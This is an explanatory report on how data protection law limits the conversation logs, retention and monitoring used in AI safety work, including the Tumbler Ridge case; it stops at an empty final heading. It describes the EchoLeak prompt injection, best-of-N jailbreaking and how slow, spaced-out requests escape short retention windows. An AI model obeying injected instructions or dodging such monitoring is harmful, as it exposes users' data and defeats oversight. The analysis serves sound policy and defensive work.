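# Conflicts between data protection law and the data needs of AI safety work

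## What data protection law requires and what data safety work uses

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use, keep and pass on information about people. AI safety work uses much of this information. To find out whether someone is using its chatbot to plan an attack, a company has to look at conversations. AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, with access to tools such as a browser or a mailbox. If an agent empties a customer's bank account, an investigator needs a record of what it read and did to find out why. Both the conversations and the agent records describe people, sometimes in detail they would share with nobody else, and the law limits how long a company may keep this information and what else it may do with it.

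Data protection limits and safety practices both protect people, though not always the same people. A short retention period protects users, and anyone they write about, from surveillance, leaks and unexpected later uses of their data, while a longer one may protect someone a user intends to harm.

The main reference point is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018. Many countries have copied parts of it, and its terms also help describe laws that differ from it.

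### Whom and what the GDPR covers

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, as well as account numbers, locations and online identifiers that single a person out indirectly. A stored chatbot conversation usually contains personal data about the account holder and often about other people, such as a brother whose drinking the user asks for advice about. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace the identifiers and the key is stored separately, are still personal data for a company that holds the key.

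The GDPR applies to "processing", which includes storage and deletion. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that processes personal data just by looking up a customer by email address. Keeping a log in case it proves useful is also processing and needs a justification. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

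Data protection law divides responsibility between the controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. A company that runs a consumer chatbot is normally the controller of the conversations. If a bank builds its own assistant on that company's model, the bank is typically the controller and the AI company its processor, bound by contract to act on documented instructions and to delete or return the data when the service ends. A processor that decides to use the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. This matters for safety because the AI company may have its own reasons to check the bank's traffic for misuse, regardless of the bank's instructions.

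### Lawful bases and reuse

Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six lawful bases in GDPR Article 6:

- the person's consent, which they may withdraw at any time;
- necessity for a contract with the person;
- necessity for compliance with a legal obligation under EU or member-state law;
- necessity to protect someone's vital interests, which in practice means their life;
- necessity for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority, again with a footing in EU or member-state law;
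- legitimate interests, which allow a necessary use if the person's rights and interests do not outweigh it.

Consent is a poor basis for misuse monitoring because the users it is meant to catch could refuse it. A company can rely on a legal obligation only where a legislature has imposed one. Private companies therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests, and the regulation's preamble names fraud prevention and network security as examples. In an opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), the joint body of the EU's national data protection regulators, restated that no lawful basis ranks above another and that a company relying on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interest must not be outweighed by the rights of the people concerned.

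Guidance for online platforms shows how safety work can have a legal basis under data protection law. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB accepts that duties to protect minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, can supply the "legal obligation" basis, provided the platform can show that its use of data is necessary and proportionate. The guidelines also confirm that a provider may rely on legitimate interests when it looks for illegal content on its own initiative, and the EDPB's report on the public consultation (2026) recorded support for this confirmation.

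Even with a lawful basis, a controller may not reuse data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one, a rule known as purpose limitation. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an explanatory article on the law, notes that many enthusiasts for large-scale data analysis wanted the principle abolished as outdated, and describes keeping it as a political choice in favour of privacy.

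Compatibility has a test of its own. Unless the new use rests on consent or on a suitable law, Article 6(4) obliges the controller to weigh at least five factors:

1. any link between the old purpose and the new one;
2. the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the person and the controller;
3. the nature of the data, and especially whether they include sensitive data or data about crimes;
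4. the possible consequences for the person;
5. safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

A company that stored conversations to show users their chat history may now want to use them to train a filter that recognises requests for weapons. The two purposes are fairly closely linked, because the filter protects the same service. But the conversations may reveal illnesses or political views, which counts against reuse, and a badly trained filter could cause innocent people to lose their accounts. Replacing names with codes before training would strengthen the case for reuse. No single factor is decisive, and competent lawyers could disagree.

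The company could have avoided most of this difficulty by naming misuse detection as a purpose at the start. Controllers must tell people the purposes when they collect the data, and must tell them again before using it for a new purpose. The GDPR also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies suitable safeguards. But the regulation's list of definitions does not include scientific research, so it is open to dispute whether a company's in-house safety studies qualify.

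### Quantity, time and erasure

Data minimisation means a controller may process only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation allows the controller to keep the data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the controller has to choose one, or at least criteria for one, and tell people about it. A company that deletes everything after 30 days has judged that it does not need the data for longer, and another company might defend a different period.

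The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted when the data are no longer necessary, when they have withdrawn the consent on which the use depended, or when the controller has used the data unlawfully. It also applies when another law requires deletion, when an online service collected the data from a child, or when the person objects to a use based on legitimate interests or a public task and the controller has no overriding grounds to continue.

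The European Union attached five exceptions, in Article 17(3). The right gives way to the extent that the controller needs the data for:

- freedom of expression and information;
- compliance with a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, or a task in the public interest or under official authority;
- public health, in the public interest;
- archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it;
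- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

National law can narrow the right further. For instance, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* refers to restrictions in Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018.

Preventing abuse is not on the list, but this matters less because a company can raise safety earlier in the argument. If it still needs a banned user's record to keep that user out, the data are still necessary. If the user objects, the company must show compelling grounds that override the objection, and a general claim that old logs are sometimes useful would probably not be enough.

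### Sensitive data, crime and transfers abroad

Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data unless an exception applies. Sensitive data includes data about health, ethnicity, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used for identification. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims and a substantial public interest laid down in law, but not legitimate interests. This is a problem for anyone who stores chatbot conversations, because people confide such information to chatbots and software can rarely separate it cleanly from the rest.

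Article 10 sets a separate rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. A private organisation may handle such data only under the control of official authority or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A list of suspected fraudsters shared among several companies may fall under this rule.

Sending personal data outside the EU requires a further legal ground. This can be a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. Without such a decision, the sender usually has to provide safeguards, most often standard contractual clauses.

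### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), requires an organisation to have a person's knowledge and consent to collect, use or disclose their information, unless a listed exception applies. Either way, the purpose must be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. PIPEDA has no general counterpart to the GDPR's legitimate interests basis, so a safety practice that users have not agreed to must fit a listed exception. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* nevertheless counts PIPEDA and California's privacy statute among the laws that share the GDPR's principles.

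*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. Federal laws cover particular sectors, such as health care and banking, and several states have general privacy statutes of their own. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, also acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company whose privacy policy promises to delete conversations after 30 days can face enforcement if it keeps them longer, even if no statute required it to delete them.

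### What safety work needs

Five safety practices depend on records about people. In misuse monitoring, software or human reviewers check users' conversations with an AI system for attempts to cause harm. Incident investigation means working out how a harm came about. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, so that its developer can find weaknesses before others do. A training-data audit is an inspection of the data a model learned from for illegal, dangerous, biased or private material. Companies also share abuse signals, such as account identifiers, patterns of behaviour or file hashes (short codes computed from a file that let others recognise copies of it), to help one another spot abusers.

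| Practice | Data it needs | For how long | Rule under most strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring | Prompts and outputs, linked to an account | Long enough to see a pattern across conversations; longer for flagged conversations | Storage limitation |
| Incident investigation | Prompts, outputs, the model's written reasoning, tool use, times, user and session codes | Until someone notices the harm, then until the inquiry ends | Data minimisation; storage limitation; right to erasure |
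| Red-teaming | Transcripts and results of attacks; sometimes real users' conversations as test material | As long as developers compare new models with old ones | Purpose limitation |
| Training-data audits | The training data or a sample, with sources and dates | As long as models trained on the data remain in use | Data minimisation; the ban on using sensitive data |
| Sharing abuse signals | Account identifiers, file hashes, patterns of behaviour | As long as the abuser may return | Purpose limitation; the rules on crime data and transfers |

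Incident investigation needs the most data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says an investigator would need activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper's test case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant, on reading it, would disclose confidential information without any action by the user. The public advisories described the flaw but left out how and why the assistant complied. To find that out, an investigator would want the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the email itself, so the evidence would include the contents of somebody's inbox.

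Ezell and colleagues propose limiting the intrusion by putting redacted logs in incident reports and having companies keep the complete versions for investigators who ask. Companies would keep the complete logs for a default period, extend it if an inquiry proved necessary, and store logs longer where an agent handles money or opens pages about weapons. They saw a model for this in Anthropic's 2025 terms, which set a default of 30 days and allowed up to two years for detected violations. They concede that a fuller investigation may be impossible where a customer's contract specifies zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or outputs after answering.

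The AI Act, the EU's 2024 product safety law for AI, will require logs to be kept for at least six months for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Drawing on 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that six months may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker introduced step by step. They recommend storing as much as possible of the information an AI agent had available, in a form nobody can alter, because a manipulated input may exist only briefly. They also acknowledge that researchers have yet to study in depth the trade-off between such logging and data minimisation. The privacy association IAPP notes in *EU Digital Laws* (2026) that holding personal data in logs for traceability makes it harder for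 people to exercise their rights of access, erasure and objection.

Red-teaming can copy personal data even though testers write most of the attacks themselves. Some attacks try to make a model repeat personal details from its training data, and if one succeeds, the red-team record will contain another copy of those details.

Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, argues that developers who collect training data from almost the whole internet cannot rely on consent, and that the volume of text makes it impossible to check by hand whether each item complies with the law. Anyone who later audits the data inherits that problem. On data minimisation, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest an inventory of the data and recommend recording dates, which would give an auditor a starting point. They also suggest replacing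 real data with synthetic data or removing identifiers where feasible. This protects the people in the data set, but it may leave an auditor less to examine when investigating how the model came to treat one ethnic group worse than another.

### Safety duties within data protection law

The GDPR also obliges controllers to do safety work. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing of the protective measures where appropriate. After a data breach, a controller must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours and describe, as far as possible, what happened and how many people it affected. This is hard to do without logs. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment is a written account of the planned use, its necessity, the risks and the measures against them.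 According to the EDPB, it is likely to be mandatory when a very large platform identifies systemic risks in its service.

Article 25 goes further and requires controllers to build protection for people's rights into the design of their systems. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text that the EDPB commissioned but that does not state the EDPB's official position, interprets this as a source of legal duties about safety in general, including harms that involve no attacker. Under this interpretation, a hospital that uses a diagnostic system must consider whether the system works, as well as whether anyone can steal the records.

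Data protection law even gives developers a reason to do something close to red-teaming. A developer may want to argue that the GDPR does not apply to its finished model because the model contains no personal data. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* summarises the EDPB's opinion that the developer must then be able to show that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, including through attacks that infer whether a particular person's data were in the training set or reconstruct the data from the model. A developer can hardly document this without trying the attacks.

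The overlap is limited because these duties concern risks that arise from handling personal data. They fit an assistant that leaks emails from a user's mailbox, but they fit much less well when a user asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, where the danger to the public has little to do with how the company treats the user's data.

### Prohibition, uncertainty and choice

When a company says that privacy law prevented a safety measure, it could be referring to any of three kinds of obstacle, each with a different remedy.

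An **express prohibition** applies when the law forbids the practice and no exception fits. Suppose a country's health code bars patient records from leaving its territory. A hospital there uses a foreign chatbot, and the supplier's safety team abroad asks for the flagged conversations. The hospital must refuse, and the conversations could be reviewed only if the law changed or a local team did the review.

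**Legal uncertainty** arises when the rules are general and nobody with authority has applied them to the practice. For example, a company might want to keep records of banned accounts for three years to recognise people who return. No provision mentions three years, no regulator has commented, and the company's lawyers disagree, so it deletes the records after three months. Guidance could resolve this without new legislation. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that companies were waiting for joint guidelines from the European Commission and the EDPB on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

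**A company's own choice** is the obstacle when the law would have allowed a practice but the company declined it for reasons of cost, reputation or sales. For example, a supplier might offer every customer zero data retention because its rivals do. After an incident, it has no logs, and its spokesman cites privacy law, although the law would have let it keep them for a month for security. Amending the law would not change the outcome in such a case.

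Uncertainty and choice are the hardest to tell apart from outside. GDPR fines for breaching the basic principles can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company may delete records early out of real caution, and deleting them may also suit it for other reasons. The best available check is often to compare the company with competitors under the same rules. If they openly keep such records and regulators have not objected, the law is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

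## How long chatbot companies may keep conversations to detect misuse

The GDPR leaves each chatbot company to choose how long it keeps conversations. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Microsoft (Copilot) all monitor conversations for misuse, and the retention periods they publish range from 72 hours to seven years.

### Consumer chatbots

Chatbot companies usually keep ordinary conversations until the user deletes them or a long default period ends. Misuse monitoring depends more on what happens to conversations that the user has deleted or never meant to save, and to those that the monitoring software has flagged.

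According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days and may keep a copy of a temporary chat for the same period for safety purposes. It may keep either for longer to meet security needs or legal obligations, and in 2025 a court order required it to keep deleted chats. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, the company may also keep banned content and the records of banned accounts for longer. The policy doesn't specify how long, but lists factors such as the sensitivity of the information and the risk if it leaked.

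According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the chat's classifier scores for up to seven. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and these scores are its estimates of how likely the text is to break the rules.

Google may keep chats for longer if a human reviewer has read them. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows it to keep these chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. The same limit applies whether the reviewer was looking for abuse or for poor answers. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which protects the user but makes these copies less useful for recognising repeat offenders.

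Microsoft does not let users opt out of human review when it suspects a violation, and it does not say how long it keeps flagged chats. Its FAQ covers the Copilot app as it was before a new version came out on 18 August 2026. Microsoft's article on chat history in the new version gives no retention period for any chats.

| Service | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Classifier scores |
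|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Possibly longer; no period given | No period given |
| Claude | No fixed limit; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No period given | 72 hours | Up to 3 years after human review | No period given |
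| Copilot (older app) | 18 months by default | No period given | No period given | No period given | No period given |

### Business customers and zero data retention

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of this traffic, which may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if they are reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, a similar extension for deleted business chats dates from 28 May 2026. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also sets 30 days for API traffic, and applies the same periods as for consumers to flagged chats (two years) and their scores (seven years).

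Google's retention period depends on the product. In early 2026, Google's *Abuse monitoring* gave a period of 55 days for the Gemini API. On its cloud platform, Google normally logs prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, keeps them for up to 90 days, and by default exempts customers who have a master agreement. Microsoft likewise stores a sample of prompts for human review only after signs of abuse, but does not say for how long. The only figure from a Microsoft employee is up to 30 days, which Singh (2025) gave in a forum answer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*.

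Eligible customers can negotiate zero data retention, with some exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's exception, described in *API and data retention*, is wider and allows the company to keep any flagged session for up to two years. Microsoft's nearest equivalent, "modified abuse monitoring", switches off storage and human review but leaves automated checks running. If those checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to turn human review back on.

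In 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Since 9 June, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability, including for customers who use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic argues that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards, and a filter that examines each request separately cannot connect them. By default no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models, the newest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos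 5.2.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares the two companies' policies. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI accepts that serious risks may show only across several interactions, but proposes detecting them with a different system, which it calls Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related conversations together and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal.

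In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check whether the system traced patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations. By November, OpenAI's documentation referred to a technical white paper. Under the same documentation, OpenAI may make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice. One form of this, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI staff read content flagged by its classifiers to investigate or prevent severe risks.

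Anthropic followed in September with a similar design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an automated system that monitors a rolling window of traffic and alerts the customer's staff. Customers can store this traffic in their own cloud accounts. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal applications with zero data retention.

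Both designs change where conversations are stored, but weeks of text about employees and clients are still kept, and the business customer now has to justify that under the GDPR. Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if someone has stolen its credentials or an employee is misusing the system, but it works much less well if the customer itself is the abuser. Anthropic partly addresses this case by still running its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems on all traffic, and OpenAI partly addresses it by receiving the category and severity of each alert.

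How long conversations are kept can depend on who sells the model. On its cloud platform, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and for OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, unless the model's provider approves an exemption.

### What a 30-day store can catch

Suppose one person makes five requests, 20 days apart. Each looks harmless, but together they amount to preparation for an attack. A company that deletes text after 30 days would never hold more than two of the requests at once. It would delete the first, for example, 10 days before the third arrived.

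In general, a company that keeps text for $W$ days holds at most $\lfloor W/g \rfloor + 1$ requests made $g$ days apart, where the brackets mean rounding down. Keeping text for 55 days would raise the number in this example to three, and the company would need to keep it for at least 80 days to hold all five at once. Google Cloud keeps flagged prompts for 90 days, which would be long enough, but no single request in this example is suspicious enough to flag.

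A thirty-day retention period is long enough to detect fast, automated attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, but it does little to catch a person who spreads requests over a longer time. A company could keep a misuse score for each request after deleting the text, and five middling scores on the same subject might prompt a closer look. But the text of the early requests would be gone by then, so a reviewer would struggle to tell an attacker from a chemistry student.

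### The legitimate-interests test on a flagged conversation

In an invented case, a woman in Lyon asks a consumer chatbot how to find out where her former husband parks his car. She mentions that she takes antidepressants and that he has stopped visiting their children. The software flags the conversation as possible stalking, and the company wants to keep the text, linked to her account, for two years.

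**Interest.** In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said a legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. Preventing a chatbot from helping stalkers easily meets these conditions. Google and OpenAI both rely on legitimate interests to detect abuse where no specific legal duty applies, and both count other people's interests as well as their own. In this case, those other people include the former husband.

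To show necessity, the company has to ask whether something less intrusive would work, and the answer may differ for each part of the plan. Refusing the request prevents one harmful answer but does not reveal whether the woman tries again in different words. Keeping only the classifier score would avoid storing her medical details, but then nobody could check whether the flag was right. Storing the text for a few weeks until a reviewer has looked at it seems easy to defend. Keeping it for a second year is harder to justify. The company should be able to show from its own past cases that, after more than twelve months, a useful number of offenders return or investigators need the text. The companies do not publish such figures on their retention pages.

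The last step, balancing, weighs the interest in detecting misuse against the woman's rights. It considers what she could reasonably expect, how sensitive the information is, what may happen to her, and how well the company protects the record. A privacy policy that mentions misuse monitoring makes it less of a surprise, though her former husband and children never saw the policy. She could lose her account, a stranger could read about her illness, and in a serious case the company might contact the police. But she may in fact be planning to follow someone. A company that restricts access and deletes mistaken flags quickly has a much better case than one that treats every flag as proof of misuse.

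How the balance comes out depends heavily on how often the flags are wrong. Imagine a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest:

- correct flags: $0.9 \times 100 = 90$;
- wrong flags: $0.001 \times 999{,}900 \approx 1{,}000$.

About 92 per cent of the roughly 1,090 flagged records concern innocent users, and the detector still misses ten harmful conversations. Most flags are wrong because harmful conversations are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless ones produces more flags than the harmful ones do. Cutting that error rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, would still leave about 100 records of innocent users alongside the 90 harmful ones.

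Monitoring can still be proportionate on these numbers, since stopping 90 serious harms may well be worth some intrusion, but it is hard to justify treating all 1,090 records alike. If the company keeps every flagged conversation for two years, it holds innocent people's records for 24,000 record-months. If reviewers clear the mistaken flags and the company deletes those records after a month, the total falls to 1,000, but somebody has to read the conversations. Anthropic's two-year and seven-year periods start when its automated systems flag a chat, and its retention page does not say whether they are shortened if a reviewer clears it.

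### Sensitive data that users volunteer

Passing the legitimate-interests test gives the company a lawful basis under Article 6, but the woman's antidepressants also bring the conversation under Article 9, which has no exception for legitimate interests. In a 2023 judgment about Meta's data collection, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a controller collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Chat histories are a fairly good example of such mixed data.

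The exceptions offer limited help. Users could refuse explicit consent, and consent may not count as freely given if the company makes it a condition of service. The exception for legal claims could cover a dispute over a user's ban, but hardly a general archive. The exception for a substantial public interest needs a basis in law. The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 provides one for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, subject to conditions. In the EU, whether such a basis exists may depend on the member state.

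On a strict reading, a company may be breaking the law whenever it archives a flagged chat that mentions an illness and no national provision covers the case. The company could cite another of the court's judgments, from 2019, which applied the ban to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, the ban applies to them only after someone asks for a link to be removed. Like a search engine, a chatbot company receives sensitive data without looking for them. But neither judgment concerned chatbots, and the comparison is weaker because a search engine points to pages others have published, whereas a chatbot company collects the conversations itself and decides how long to keep them.

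Microsoft asks Copilot users not to enter information about their health, religion or sexual orientation that they would not want Microsoft to use, and Google gives a similar warning about confidential information. These warnings affect what users can expect, but Article 9 of the GDPR has no exception that lets a company process sensitive data because a user ignored a warning.

### Automated bans and the reuse of flagged chats

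Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Using sensitive data in these decisions needs further justification.

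Losing a free chatbot account may be too minor to count as a significant effect, but that is harder to argue for a translator who depends on the account for work. For serious violations of its API rules, Google may also permanently close access to "other Google services", which would severely harm some people.

A company cannot avoid the rule on automated decisions by involving a human only nominally. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts as automated because human involvement was little more than symbolic. The same year the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that bans anyone above a certain classifier score, with an employee clicking to confirm, would face the same argument. Human review intrudes on the user's privacy, but in these cases the law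 also requires it as a safeguard. A system in which nobody may read the text therefore needs another way to hear appeals.

Companies also want to reuse flagged chats to train better classifiers. Google tells Gemini users this in advance by listing updates to its safety classifiers among its legitimate interests. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company train models for its trust and safety team on flagged chats. By May 2026, according to text captured by ConductAtlas, Anthropic could use flagged chats to improve detection and to "advance AI safety research", even if the user had opted out of model training. Safety research is a broad purpose, and it might surprise a user who had opted out.

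For business traffic, by contrast, Google promises not to train any AI model on its abuse-monitoring logs. This reassures customers, but it means Google can't use those logs as a source of real training examples. Such examples need to be checked before use anyway. If a company trained a new classifier on the 1,090 unchecked flags in the example above, eleven in twelve of the examples labelled harmful would be harmless.

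### Clio and what aggregate methods leave out

Anthropic has also tried to learn about misuse without having staff read individual conversations, using a system described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa et al., 2024). A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system then turns the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters. Claude writes a title and description for each cluster. The system drops clusters that cover too few users or conversations, and Claude then removes any descriptions that might still identify someone. Analysts see a map of topics, such as help with job applications, and how common each one is.

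The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for random guessing. This is a good result, but real conversations are messier. The researchers also used a model to look for private information at successive stages of processing, and found much less of it in the cluster descriptions than in the original conversations.

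Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation looked like a clear violation. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged harmless chats about role-playing games because the chats mentioned attacks and damage. Finding a whole category of wrong flags could spare many users a human review of their conversations.

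The features that protect privacy also limit what such a system can do about an individual. A lone offender with an unusual plan may fall below the minimum cluster size and not appear in the results. The five requests made 20 days apart might be sorted into five different clusters, each full of innocent questions. Anthropic could remove the spam network's accounts only because it had kept identifiable records that it could trace the cluster back to. The finished map may be anonymous, but producing it means processing every conversation in the sample, which requires a lawful basis like any other use.

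### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

American regulators can press companies on safety and privacy at the same time. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed in October that it began investigating possible consumer protection violations that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

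An inquiry that covers both incidents and privacy policies creates two risks for a company. If it deleted the relevant conversations after 30 days, it may be unable to show how an incident happened or whether its safeguards worked. If it kept them longer than it had promised users, the agency could treat the promise as deceptive. The second risk is well established. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that included keeping children's Alexa voice recordings despite parents' requests to delete them. A company can reduce both risks by publishing a longer retention period for flagged conversations and following it. An open-ended right to keep data "for security reasons" allows more flexibility but leaves the company open to more questions from a regulator.

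### Mostly a company's own choice

For most misuse monitoring, the obstacle to keeping conversations is a company's own choice. The GDPR requires companies to justify how long they keep data, and Anthropic and Google openly keep some conversations for years. Anthropic's changes to zero data retention also suggest that retention is a company's choice. It withdrew the option for its best models in June 2026, then offered it again in September, temporarily and to some customers, citing those customers' needs. Banks and hospitals may well have confidentiality duties that make outside storage difficult, but a supplier that offers zero retention to everyone who asks is making a commercial decision.

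The law is unclear about flagged conversations that contain sensitive data, and about how long a company may keep a flag that nobody has checked. A strict reading of Article 9 comes closest to an express prohibition, and it would be much more likely to prohibit a two-year archive of flagged chats than a brief automated check.

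## Telling the police: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI found that a ChatGPT user had been describing gun violence. It closed her account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Canadians have since argued about whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report such users, and whether the country's privacy law discouraged OpenAI from reporting Van Rootselaar.

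### From the ban to the lawsuits

OpenAI's automated review flagged the account first. A small team trained on the company's usage policies examines such cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that the team's test for going to the police was whether it found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended contacting Canadian police, according to SOFX's *OpenAI leadership overruled staff warnings to report school shooter to police*. OpenAI's leadership decided the case did not meet the threshold.

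After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, evading the systems that OpenAI uses to stop banned users from returning. The company discovered the account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had published her name.

Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reports that Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She also injured dozens of people. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting and later handed over the second account as well. When the Wall Street Journal revealed the June decision, Evan Solomon, the federal minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa.

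Two days after that meeting, on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon. Briefly's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reproduces her explanation that OpenAI had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June. She also announced that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. *OpenAI bows to Canadian pressure over Tumbler Ridge shooting failures* (2026) quotes her as calling the new referral criteria "more flexible", to allow for what a user may leave unsaid. Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, reports that OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police forces and said it would have reported the June messages under the new rules. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting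 the police.

In March, the family of a 12-year-old girl badly wounded in the shooting sued OpenAI. By early September, relatives of victims had brought seven cases in a federal court in California, and 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students from the school, were joining them. Later that month, British Columbia's attorney general announced that the province was also suing OpenAI in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The premier had already accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

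Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In December it added that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, says the company contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support its claim that the model did not simply go along with her, but they also mean that the software detected a problem with her requests more than 1,800 times. A few days earlier, the judge had refused to seal her conversations in full and allowed only narrow redactions.

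### What the emergency exceptions allow

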